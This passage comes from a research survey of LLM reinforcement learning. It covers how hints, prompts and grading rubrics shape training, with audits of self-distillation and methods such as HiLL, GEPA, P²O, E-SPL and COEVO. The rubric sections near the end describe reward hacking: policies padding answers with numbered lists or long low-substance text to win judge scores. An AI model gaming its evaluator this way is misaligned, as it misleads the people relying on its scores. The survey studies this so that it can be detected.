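For U, the correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on AppWorld, from −0.56 to 0.46 on ALFWorld, and from −0.06 to 0.71 on the retail tasks. The low correlations came from leakage. On ALFWorld, the model could copy the reference's last action without the steps leading up to it. On the retail tasks, it could take the answer from the hint without making the required changes to the database.

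Another candidate is how far the hint shifts the probabilities of the student's tokens, in either direction. This measure did better, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.95 in eight of the nine combinations, but −0.84 in the ninth. It doesn't distinguish good shifts from bad ones. Hints made from the student's failed attempts shifted the probabilities more than hints made from its successes, but taught far less. In Tian and colleagues' mathematics runs, the full solution caused the largest shift at every model size but was not the best hint at 4B or 8B.

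The most reliable measure looks at where the hint lowers probabilities:

contrast = average over error steps of (drop at the error − usual drop at that step)

A judge model marks the errors. The drop at a step is the average amount by which the hint lowers the log probability of the student's tokens, counting any rise as zero. The usual drop is the average drop at the same step number across attempts at the same task. Suppose the student makes a wrong tool call at step 6. If the drop there is 0.9 and the usual drop at step 6 is 0.3, this error contributes the difference, 0.6.

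The correlation was positive in all nine combinations, but it ranged from 0.10, barely better than guessing, to 0.94. Choosing each task's hint by this measure still gave better results than choosing at random. This measure is a promising way to avoid training a model for every candidate hint, though Zou and colleagues tested it only on agents.

### What happens when the hint is wrong or missing?

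A student may improve for reasons other than the hint. For example, OPSD's thinking-mode teacher could teach the student something even if the hint were empty. To measure the hint's effect, researchers have to remove or replace it and keep everything else the same. Several groups did this between August and October 2026.

For their August 2026 audit, *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 math problems and tested it on MATH-500 and three competitions with thinking mode off.

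| Teacher's mode | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Correct solution | 59.4% |
| Thinking | None | 60.3% |
| Non-thinking | Correct solution | 59.5% |
| Non-thinking | Solution to another problem | 67.6% |
| No training | – | 35.6% |

When the teacher used thinking mode, the student gained about 24 points whether or not the teacher was given the solution. Most likely, the student learned to answer more like the same model already does in thinking mode.

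The result for the non-thinking teacher, where the wrong solution beat the right one by eight points, looks more damning but is hard to interpret, because Shrestha and Tessier capped each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss at 0.0000001 in these runs. If the cap works as it does in OPSD, it removes the pull towards nearly every token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. In the earlier three-token example, only "test" would escape the cap, and the update would make it slightly more likely even though the teacher gives it the lowest probability. The student would be moving away from its teacher, which could explain why a misinformed teacher did less harm. The runs with a thinking teacher used a normal cap of 0.06 and don't have this problem.

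*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (September 2026) also reported that unrelated solutions can be useful. Averaged over five model settings, a teacher given the solution to a different problem did better than one given only the correct answer.

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, also published in September 2026, Zhang, Chow and colleagues give the most careful estimate of what a reference adds. They prepared six references for each of 5,319 problems, ranging from the answer alone to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens, all ending in the same answer. The teacher used thinking mode, while the student trained with it off and was tested with it on.

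After 100 training steps with no reference, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points on new problems. It gained 1.7 points with the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with either the correct answer or the full trace, and 3.1 with a polished solution, the most of any reference. So more than half of the best gain needed no reference. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.4, but it is no longer significant after correcting for the six references tested.

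SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, scored 2.0 points higher after 50 steps when trained with the full trace than when trained without a reference. By step 100, all the students that Zhang and colleagues compared had fallen below the untrained model, though the one trained with the trace had fallen the least. When the student practised in thinking mode with the same references, training lowered its accuracy in both model families.

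Qiu and Agarwal's October audit covers three sizes of Qwen3 and five competitions, with three training runs per condition. They again paired a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student. When they tested without thinking, students whose teacher saw only the problem beat students whose teacher also saw the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. Only the 1.7B difference is small enough to be chance. When they tested with thinking, the differences were small and neither group was consistently ahead. When teacher, practice and tests all used the same mode, training with the solution brought no lasting gain.

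The model's thinking mode improves its non-thinking mode, with or without a solution, which Qiu and Agarwal call *reasoning arbitrage*. Their finding for matching modes contradicts that of Shrestha and Tessier, who report a 24-point gain with thinking off throughout. The two groups used different problems, length limits and caps on the loss, and the difference in caps seems most likely to explain the disagreement.

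*How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (Yu and Gorlla, 2026), also from October, reports an audit on financial reasoning with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. When the student fails a problem, a copy of the student reads the correct answer, finds the first faulty step and writes a short critique. Training cuts the attempt just before that step, gives the teacher the critique, and distils the next 100 tokens. In the control condition, the critique is always "Your mistake is conceptual."

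| Training | Accuracy on 238 problems |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| OPSD with the full solution | 70.4% |
| Targeted critique | 72.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 72.5% |

The fixed sentence did as well as a critique of the actual mistake. The scores are averages of five runs, and the gain of about three points over the untrained model is only just large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs. Yu and Gorlla conclude that most of the benefit comes from where training intervenes. That is plausible, but finding the place required the correct answer, so privileged information still entered the training. The teacher's prompt also said that the student had originally made an error at this point. A run with the same sentence at a random step would test whether the location matters.

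### Why small gains are hard to trust

Many of these differences are no larger than the errors in measuring them. AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Robert and Qader cite evidence that two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by up to 15 points. Averaging 12 attempts per question removes much of that variation, but the score still depends on which 30 questions are on the test. If the benefit of a hint varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 30 questions is 20/√30, or 3.7 points. Kara and Ersoy's lead of 5.3 points over the reference solution would then be only 1.4 standard errors.

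Picking the best checkpoint also inflates scores. Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but it can still account for most of a gain. In Tian and colleagues' main 4B run, the model trained with the full solution as a hint beat the untrained model by about 3 points at its best checkpoints, but by less than 1 point at the end of training. The untrained model's score isn't inflated this way because it has only one checkpoint. Comparisons between hints are less affected, because the best checkpoint is chosen from the same number for each hint.

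Contamination is another problem, because a higher score may reflect better recall of a test the model saw in pre-training. According to Robert and Qader, some models were pre-trained on parts of AIME 2024 and can complete half of its problems from memory, yet fail on tests published later. Three of Qiu and Agarwal's five competitions are from November 2025 or later, too recent for Qwen3 to have seen.

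Robert and Qader report that even random rewards can raise Qwen models' scores, because training brings out habits the models acquired in pre-training. Llama and OLMo models don't show the effect. When a method improves a Qwen model, the information in the training signal may therefore have contributed little, and nearly all the comparisons of hint types use Qwen.

Robert and Qader ask for four controls:

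- an empty or random hint in place of the real one;
- equal computing for every method;
- tests from before and after the model's training data was collected;
- a replication outside the Qwen family.

The audits make a case for three more:

- a hintless teacher that runs in the same mode as the hinted one;
- several training runs, with a checkpoint that the researchers fix in advance or choose on separate problems;
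- tests with thinking on and off, and with more than one length limit.

None of these studies has all seven. The study by Zhang and colleagues comes close, but its outside tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Qiu and Agarwal used newer tests, but their main comparison of teachers with and without hints covers only Qwen models.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

In the mathematics studies, showing the teacher more of the solution doesn't reliably teach the student more, and much of the gain in OPSD-style training remains without the solution. Results differ on showing the teacher only the final answer. This did harm in Yu and colleagues' runs with a larger teacher, but came within 0.2 points of showing the full solution in Tian and colleagues' 4B and 8B runs.

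Whether the solution helps or hurts seems to depend mostly on whether the model is tested with thinking on. With thinking on, Zhang and colleagues found that a good reference adds one or two points, and Qiu and Agarwal found little difference. With thinking off, both found that the solution can lower scores by ten points or more. Answer length explains at least part of this drop. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without thinking, Qwen3-1.7B scored 10.8 points higher after training with no reference than after training with the full trace, but it also wrote longer answers. When they graded only the first 4,000 or so tokens, training with the full trace gave the higher score. A teacher that has the solution may keep a non-thinking student from learning to write out long working.

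Hints work differently for agents. Zou and colleagues found that full records of successful attempts, or trajectory hints, usually beat short hints, and that including what the agent observed along the way helped the non-thinking models on ALFWorld and AppWorld. Trajectory hints also beat skill and checklist hints in most settings when training included GRPO's reward. The quality of the content mattered too, as hints written by GLM-5.2 beat the same kinds of hint written by Qwen3.7-Plus by up to 36 points on ALFWorld. Hints can give an agent facts it can't deduce, such as what is in a cupboard or how an app responds, whereas a mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it.

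Kara and Ersoy's method and Yu and Gorlla's both concentrate training on the first mistake, and Zou and colleagues' best predictor measures how well a hint does that. The content of the critique appears to matter in only one of the first two studies, perhaps because a 1.7B model needs a hint that shows the corrected step, while a 20B model needs only a warning that a mistake is coming.

These audits cover self-distillation, in which a teacher without a hint still provides a signal if it runs in another mode. They are much weaker evidence about methods such as SAGE and POPE, in which the student itself has to produce a correct attempt with the help of the hint. A solution to a different problem is unlikely to help it do that. Qiu and Agarwal tested Qwen3 models on problems that the models had failed 12 times. When the models were given a solution to a different problem, less than 2% of their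 new attempts were correct, compared with between 41% and 64% when they were given the right solution.

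## How can hints and prompts improve together with the model?

A hint that helps early in training may become useless once the model can solve the problem alone, and the problems the model still fails may need different hints. Several methods therefore rewrite the hints during training based on the model's latest failures. Some write a separate hint for each problem, while others improve general instructions that thousands of problems share.

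### HiLL: a second model that learns to write hints

HiLL, the method that Xia and colleagues built around hint reliance, trains two models at once. The policy solves problems, and a separate hint writer, which starts out as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, helps it with the ones it fails. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem without a hint.
2. If all eight fail, the hint writer receives the problem, one failed attempt picked at random, and the reference solution. It writes four hints.
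3. The policy makes eight new attempts with each hint, and a program scores the hint on the results.
4. The attempts made with the best hint replace the eight failures, and GRPO updates the policy on them with the hint still in the prompt.
5. GRPO also updates the hint writer, treating the four hints as a group of rollouts.

A hint that reveals the final answer or a key intermediate result is invalid and scores −0.2. The score of a valid hint is

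R = [1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G] × exp(−max(ρ̂, 0) / T)

Here p is the share of the G hinted attempts that succeed, ρ̂ is the hint reliance per token, averaged over the correct attempts, and T is 0.3. The factor in brackets is the chance of a mixed group. The exponential lowers the score when correct attempts depend heavily on the hint.

Suppose the hint writer produces these four hints for the base-b problem. The success counts and reliance values are invented.

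| Hint | Successes in eight | Reliance per token | Mixed-group factor | Reliance factor | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write both numerals in terms of b and look for a way to remove it | 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | +1.28 |
| Compare the second numeral with nine times the first | 4 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.51 | +0.63 |
| The same comparison, with instructions for every later step | 8 | – | 0 | – | 0 | −0.70 |
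| The answer is 70 | – | – | – | – | −0.20 | −1.22 |

The most general hint scores highest, even though the policy succeeds more often with two of the others. With eight attempts, the mixed-group factor rises only from 0.66 for one success to 0.99 for four, so reliance often determines which of the working hints scores highest.

The table below shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints. Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method, uses fixed hints from a separate teacher model.

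| Method | Who writes the hints | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Scaf-GRPO | An outside teacher | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| SAGE | The policy | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL | A trained hint writer | 24.6% | 44.2% |

HiLL beats both GRPO and the fixed hints by about three points, but each step takes 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on the Llama model and 2.6 times as long on Qwen2.5-7B. Its lead over SAGE is smaller, at 0.7 and 1.9 points. In the Llama run, the hint writer is much better at mathematics than the policy it helps, judging by Liao and colleagues' scores for the untrained models. Xia and colleagues don't report a run with the same hint writer left untrained, so it is unclear how much of HiLL's gain comes from training the writer and how much from using a capable model that sees the failed attempt.

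The reliance factor changed the hints. For a problem about where two moving lines meet, the fully trained writer used 18 words to suggest introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. A writer trained without the factor used 108 words to set up the coordinates and both lines. The policy succeeded in one of eight attempts with the short hint and three of eight with the long one.

Short hints can still give too much away. In another of Xia and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. HiLL's hint usefully points to a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10, but it also includes the phrase "just above 25", and the diagonal is exactly 25. Because HiLL averages reliance over the whole solution, a leak that affects only the last few tokens barely lowers the score. The validity check therefore has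 to catch leaked answers, and it evidently doesn't catch hints that give a value very close to the answer.

### GEPA: searching for instructions that many tasks can share

A general instruction is harder to write than a hint for one problem, because no single reference solution shows what would help on other problems. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches for a general instruction by trial and error, changing only the model's prompt and not its weights. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, after the two parts of the method.

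The genetic part creates new prompts by *mutation*. GEPA runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the model's reasoning, the score and any feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then reads the prompt and these records, identifies what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it unless the average score improves. It then runs each surviving prompt on a larger set of selection tasks and stores the score for each task.

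In one experiment, the prompt began as a single line asking for a search query based on a question and a summary of the documents already found. The evolved version explains that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and that the next query should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

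The Pareto part decides which prompt to mutate next. Always choosing the prompt with the best average can trap the search, because every new version then descends from the same idea. Suppose GEPA has three prompts and four selection tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

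GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps C, despite its low average, because only C solves task 4. It then randomly picks a prompt to mutate, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt has the top score, so A has a 75% chance and C a 25% chance. A search that used only average scores would never mutate C, and would lose whatever instruction solves task 4.

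On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts, partly because a text explanation of a failure contains far more information than a reward of 0. But the model still needs the evolved prompt for every use, and GEPA can't teach it anything that an instruction can't convey.

### One cycle of P²O

P²O uses GEPA to find prompts for problems the model keeps failing, then trains the model to do without them. With a training set of 5,000 problems, one cycle has four stages:

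1. **Collecting failures.** The model makes six attempts at every problem. A problem counts as hard if at most one attempt succeeds. In one run, 1,980 problems were hard after the first pass.
2. **Evolving templates.** GEPA sets aside 300 of the hard problems for selection and takes its feedback from the others. A copy of the model from before training reads the failures and rewrites the instruction templates, while the current policy tests them. After 10,000 rollouts the search stops. A program then picks templates one at a time, always taking the one that solves the most selection problems not yet covered, until no template adds another.
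3. **Training.** On the next pass, each attempt at a hard problem gets a template drawn at random, with better templates likelier. The bare update then trains the model to write the resulting solutions without the template.
4. **Collecting what remains.** Problems with at most one success in six go into the next search.

New templates depend on what the updated model still gets wrong, and they in turn affect the next update. The problems, the verifier and the copy of the model that rewrites the templates stay the same for all ten passes.

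A problem leaves the hard set as soon as two attempts succeed, even if both used a template. On the next pass, the model tries the problem without a template, and if it fails, the problem returns to the search. Hard problems can therefore alternate between practice with a template and tests without one.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions, and tested it on six other benchmarks without templates:

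| Training | Rollouts per pass | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.9% |
| GRPO, six attempts | 30,000 | 54.8% |
| GRPO, eight attempts | 40,000 | 54.9% |
| GRPO, twelve attempts | 60,000 | 54.7% |
| P²O with one round of reflection instead of GEPA | – | 50.4% |
| P²O | 40,000 | 63.0% |

P²O scores 8.1 points higher than eight-attempt GRPO, which uses the same number of rollouts. Using the extra rollouts on better prompts helped more here than using them on more attempts. The gain was largest on AIME 2024, where P²O scored 55.3% and the eight-attempt run scored 35.6%.

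P²O did worse than plain GRPO when it used only one round of reflection after each pass. Lu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from alternating between improving the prompts and improving the policy. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the one-round version also alternates. It also writes separate advice for each hard problem, whereas GEPA's templates serve many problems. The result does suggest that advice needs testing before a model trains on it. A run that kept the first set of templates for all ten passes would show how much the repeated searches add.

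Having more failures to work from also helped the search. In runs without the token mask, limiting the hard set to problems with no successes lowered the average from 64.2% to 62.1%, apparently because GEPA had too few problems. Including every problem with up to three successes made almost no difference.

### Are the hard problems really becoming solvable?

The number of unsolved problems fell steadily over P²O's training. Any effective training would produce some of that drop, and problems solved with a template also count as solved. Looking at the 1,980 hard problems gives a better idea of what the templates contribute.

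Lu and colleagues froze the model after the first pass and had it attempt each problem six more times with a template and six without. Even without templates, it succeeded 47.7% of the time, and only 745 problems still had at most one success, so most of the problems due to receive a template no longer needed one. Many had probably looked hard because the model tried them early in the pass, before it had improved, or because it was unlucky in six attempts.

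Templates raised the success rate on the whole set to 53.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. Of the 559 problems where all six new unassisted attempts failed, 202 were solved at least once with a template. This overstates the templates' effect, because Lu and colleagues selected the problems by their failures in that same sample, and six more unassisted attempts would also have solved some of them. The 5.3-point gain doesn't have this bias, and a gain of that size on hard problems is still useful when it recurs over ten passes.

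GEPA might also write answers into the templates, but leaked answers probably explain little of the gain, particularly since the benchmarks contain different problems and the model takes them without a template. The search usually has access to fewer than 300 of the hard problems, and GEPA keeps a template only if it helps with selection problems whose answers the search could not access. About 20 templates also serve thousands of problems, so they have little room for individual answers.

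### E-SPL: keeping the evolved prompts

P²O removes its templates because the aim is a model that works without them. E-SPL, the method in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, February 2026), keeps the evolved text in the system prompt after training. The evolved prompts are part of the task specification rather than hints, so training can keep them in the update without having to ensure transfer to a bare prompt.

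At each step, E-SPL runs the policy on ten problems under each of three system prompts, with five rollouts per combination. It uses the same rollouts to update the weights and to identify which prompt worked best. A copy of the model from before training then compares successful and failed attempts under the winning prompt and proposes at most two edits per problem. It merges these into one revision of short principles, such as a reminder to test small cases. Occasionally it also combines principles from several prompts.

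Success rates from different steps aren't comparable, because both the problems and the weights change. E-SPL therefore uses only the ranking of the three prompts at each step and feeds it into TrueSkill, a rating system for players in games. Each prompt has an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, and E-SPL favours prompts with a high μ + 2σ. For example, a newer prompt with μ = 25 and σ = 4 scores 33, so it gets priority over a familiar prompt with μ = 27 and σ = 2, which scores 31.

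The mathematics experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters:

| Training | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Prompt evolution alone | 57.3% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| GRPO alone | 56.3% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| GRPO with as many rollouts as E-SPL | – | 50.5% | 39.2% |
| Prompt evolution, then GRPO | 58.1% | – | – |
| E-SPL | 60.6% | 52.7% | 45.1% |

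E-SPL, which evolves the prompt while training the model, beats doing either alone on all three tests. It also scored highest on a web-style search task with the model gpt-oss-120b, at 48.6%, compared with 44.2% for GRPO alone and 34.0% for prompt evolution alone. The extra reflection adds only about 20% to training time.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie call the two forms of learning deeply synergistic. If that means the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, only the BeyondAIME result supports it. On that test, prompt evolution added 3.5 points, GRPO added 2.3, and E-SPL, which combines them, added 8.6. E-SPL added less than the sum of the separate gains on AIME (12.0 points against 16.4) and HMMT (13.4 against 20.0), so the improvements from the two forms of learning seem to partly overlap on those tests. The BeyondAIME result is also the most reliable of the three, since three runs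 of E-SPL averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4.

E-SPL scored 2.5 points higher than the run that evolved prompts first and trained the weights afterwards. This comparison is the most direct test of whether prompts and weights should adapt to each other, and the result fits the idea that prompts work better when they are revised to address the current model's mistakes. However, 2.5 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, and the prompts-first run had only one pass of prompt evolution.

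Keeping the lessons in a prompt lets people read and correct them. One evolved principle gives a formula for the largest whole number that divides every value of a product (n − a₁)(n − a₂)… for whole numbers n. For n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), the formula gives 12, but the correct answer is 24. Zhang, Chen and Stadie note that the formula is only a lower bound. The same mistake would be much harder to find if training had stored it in the weights. The disadvantage is that the model needs its evolved prompt to perform at its best. They suggest eventually moving principles that have become routine into the weights, for example by context distillation.

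### COEVO: editing only the strategy advice

*COEVO* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, September 2026) splits the system prompt into a fixed part and a part that changes along with the model's weights. The fixed part contains the task statement, the tool instructions and the required answer format, while the changing part contains advice on strategy. The reward and the evaluator also stay fixed, so an edit to the prompt can't make the task easier by redefining success.

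Whereas E-SPL judges prompts by their success rates, COEVO also measures how the model behaves under them. One measurement is *entropy*, −Σ P(v) log P(v), which shows how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and two with equal probabilities give 0.69. The other is the attention that the model's answers give to each sentence of the advice, a rough sign of whether the model uses it. COEVO compares both with their averages so far in training and chooses a type of edit:

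| Entropy | Attention to the advice | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Expand: add another strategy |
| Low | High | Relax: turn strict rules into suggestions |
| High | Low | Clarify: state the goal and when the advice applies |
| High | High | Consolidate: merge overlapping or conflicting advice |

Every five training steps, the current policy proposes eight edits of the chosen type. COEVO freezes the policy, tests the old prompt and the new ones on the latest batch of tasks, and adopts an edit only if it moves the measurements in the intended direction without hurting performance too much. In one run, it accepted 11 of 20 revisions. An early one had the model classify each problem before choosing a tool. Later, when the model was attending closely to the advice but its answers had become too uniform, COEVO softened an instruction so that the model should consider invoking a tool rather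 than "must invoke" one.

On AIME 2025, COEVO beat the best of three fixed prompts by about four points with each of three Qwen models. It raised accuracy from 40.6% to 44.2% with the 4B model, from 61.4% to 65.6% with the 9B model, and from 77.8% to 81.7% with the 27B model. On programming tasks, it led by 1.8 points with the 4B model and 3.7 points with the 9B model.

Chen, Bao and colleagues tested the 4B models under the same three fixed prompts to check whether the better prompts had also produced better weights. The model trained with COEVO averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.8% for the best model trained with a fixed prompt. This is the clearest sign in their results that changing the prompt during training can improve the weights.

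They also varied the information that guides the edits:

| What guides the edits | Average accuracy | Pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 40.2% | 66.7% |
| Entropy alone | 42.0% | 70.0% |
| Reward alone, in the style of E-SPL | 41.6% | 66.7% |
| Entropy and attention | 44.3% | 73.3% |

The version guided by reward alone did better than COEVO during training but worse on the test, and its entropy fell further. Chen, Bao and colleagues think this version settled too early on strategies that were already working. That is plausible, but the differences in pass@12 amount to one or two problems out of 30, and they list only one training seed. With one of the fixed prompts, the 9B model's accuracy fell 6.4 percentage points between steps 75 and 100, from 51.7% to 45.3%, which is more than COEVO's lead.

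COEVO also uses considerably more compute. Five steps of training the 4B model on mathematics take 320 rollouts, and testing nine prompts on one batch can take another 576. A full run may therefore need up to 2.8 times as many rollouts as training with a fixed prompt, and the fixed-prompt runs did not get extra rollouts to match.

### Who should write the prompts?

A stronger model would seem the obvious choice to write prompts for a weaker one. Lu and colleagues tested this by having Kimi-K2, a much larger model, rewrite P²O's templates in place of the original copy of the policy. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks was:

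| Model and training set | GRPO, six attempts | P²O, teacher-written | P²O, self-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath-5K | 54.8% | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepScaler-5K | 60.5% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath-10K | 54.5% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepScaler-10K | 55.2% | 59.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepMath-5K | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepScaler-5K | 61.7% | 63.3% | 65.6% |

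Self-written templates won all six comparisons with the token mask, usually by a small margin. Without the mask, they won three of four and lost the fourth to the teacher's templates by 2.8 points. If it made no difference who wrote the templates, the self-written ones would win at least nine of the ten comparisons only about 1% of the time. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it is usually smaller than the 4.5 points in the first row.

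The 4B model ended up better after practising with its own templates than with the teacher's, even though the teacher's templates initially worked better as prompts. After the first pass on DeepMath-5K without the mask, when both versions still had identical weights, the model solved 24.4% of the selection problems with the teacher's templates and 16.2% with its own. By the end of training, the version that had practised with the teacher's templates scored 57.9% on the benchmarks, while the version that had used its own scored 64.2%.

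Lu and colleagues explain this by saying that a model can more easily absorb advice close to its own way of reasoning. The teacher's templates may lead the policy to write solutions it would hardly ever write without them, so it retains less of the skill once the template is removed. This fits the idea behind hint reliance, but the higher success rate alone explains little of the difference. Going from 16.2% to 24.4% raises the minimum reliance by only ln(24.4/16.2), or about 0.4 nats for a whole solution. Any extra reliance would have to come mostly from a different style or method of solution, and Lu and colleagues don't report measuring it.

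Any mismatch is probably spread across much of the solution. If a few extreme tokens were responsible, the mask should have helped most with the teacher's templates. With those templates, it raised the 4B model's score by only 0.6 points on DeepMath-5K and lowered it by 1.2 points on DeepScaler-5K.

A stronger prompt writer can still be useful when the solver keeps using the prompt. In *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a frozen Qwen3-4B writes database queries while another model repeatedly revises its instructions. The solver's accuracy was 57.2% with the initial prompt, 62.2% when an untrained Qwen3-4B revised it, and 65.2% when GPT-5 did. Because the solver's weights don't change, only its performance with the prompt matters, so a stronger writer's advantage carries over directly.

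Training the writer helped even more. Chen, Xu and colleagues rewarded a 4B writer for how much each revision improved the solver's accuracy, and it reached 67.3%, ahead of GPT-5. Each figure is the best result from 25 rounds of revision, which inflates them all. The trained writer also raised a different solver's accuracy from 57.7% to 64.4% without further training, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to one solver.

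When a hint will later be removed, the equivalent reward would be how much the policy improves without it after training on the hinted attempts. Measuring this would require a separate training run for each candidate hint, followed by enough unhinted attempts to detect a small change. HiLL and P²O use substitutes that need less compute. HiLL rewards mixed results and low reliance on the hint. P²O selects templates by success while the template is present, the measure on which the teacher's templates looked better.

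It is less clear whether the model that writes the hints or prompts should change along with the policy. When Zhang, Chen and Stadie let the current policy edit E-SPL's prompts, it did consistently worse than the copy from before training. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for solving problems, so its ability to revise instructions may get worse without anything correcting it. COEVO lets the current policy write the edits, but tests each one before adopting it.

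Tests on small batches still let some bad edits through, so the search also needs a way to undo them. When Chen, Xu and colleagues always revised the latest prompt, accuracy on one database fell from 56% to below 30% and never recovered. Allowing the search to return to earlier prompts that had worked better prevented the collapse. GEPA's pool of prompts and E-SPL's ratings similarly let the search return to earlier prompts. HiLL's hints don't build on one another, but a bad update to its hint writer can affect every later hint.

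## Can the standard of success be improved in the same loop?

The methods in the previous section rewrite hints and prompts, but a fixed verifier still decides which attempts succeed, so a bad hint scores badly. Nothing in the loop would catch a bad change to the standard itself. If someone changed the expected answer to the base-b problem from 70 to 56, attempts that reached 56 would earn full reward and the success rate would rise.

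Unlike mathematics problems, whose answers don't need revising, essays, advice and explanations have no single correct answer. A language model, called the *judge*, usually scores them against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. Rubrics are imperfect from the start, which is a good reason to improve them during training.

### How a rubric can come to reward the wrong thing

Suppose users ask whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer must warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. At first, half of the model's eight answers include the warning. Training soon makes all eight include it, so the criterion no longer separates them. A second model, trained to write rubrics that tell answers apart, then adds "ends with a numbered list of precautions", because four of the eight answers do. The first model learns to end every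 answer with a list, even if the list is padding, and its scores rise again without the advice getting any better.

Fixed rubrics have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that meet a completeness criterion by writing long answers with little substance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how policies exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak criteria before training begins. But when the rubric changes during training, the criteria can come to reflect the policy's own habits.

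### Why a rubric can't simply stay fixed

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) derives the need for change from the way a policy learns. Let E(y) be the score of answer y. If training moves a small probability ε from answer y₂ to answer y₁, the expected score changes by

ε [E(y₁) − E(y₂)]

If all eight answers score 1, no such move raises the expected score, and GRPO's advantages collapse.

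Near ties may be worse than exact ties. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so if four answers score 0.91 and four score 0.90, their advantages are about +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. As the real differences between answers shrink, the judge's small errors determine more of the training, because the advantages stay just as large.

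*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how often all answers in a group receive the same score. This happened in 24.5% of groups even with the paper's method, which updates the rubrics during training. In 95.5% of those tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. The rubrics had become too easy for the policy, although some of the tied answers may have been equally good.

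In the DynamicRubric experiments, the policy trained for one round, then continued with either the old rubric writer or one updated on the policy's new answers. The updated writer led to larger gains on all four writing tests. The comparison covers only one extra round, but the result fits the theory.

### Three ways to train the rubric writer

The main difference between the three methods is how they decide which of two answers should score higher.

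| Method | What earns the rubric writer a reward | What decides which answer is better | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM, May 2026 | A wide gap between a newer and an older answer | The newer answer counts as better | The judge |
| DynamicRubric, July 2026 | Splitting the current answers, and ordering ranked answers correctly | An existing set of rankings | The judge and the rankings |
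| RACE, October 2026 | Preserving a gap between answers that the old rubric barely separated | The old rubric's scores | The judge |

### EvoLM: newer answers against older ones

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, use one Qwen3-8B model both to answer questions and to write rubrics. Training alternates between 50 steps of each, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B acts as the judge. To train the rubric writing, the program pairs a current answer a⁺ with an answer a⁻ from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The reward for a rubric is

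R = 0.7 [J(a⁺) − J(a⁻)] + 0.3 F

J is the judge's score under that rubric, and F is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. If the newer answer scores 0.8 and the older one 0.5, the reward for a valid rubric is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51.

This method needs no human labels, but it assumes that newer answers are better. That assumption fails when the policy is getting worse, which is when the loop most needs correcting. For example, if the policy has started adding pointless lists, newer answers contain more of them, and a criterion that demands a list earns a reward.

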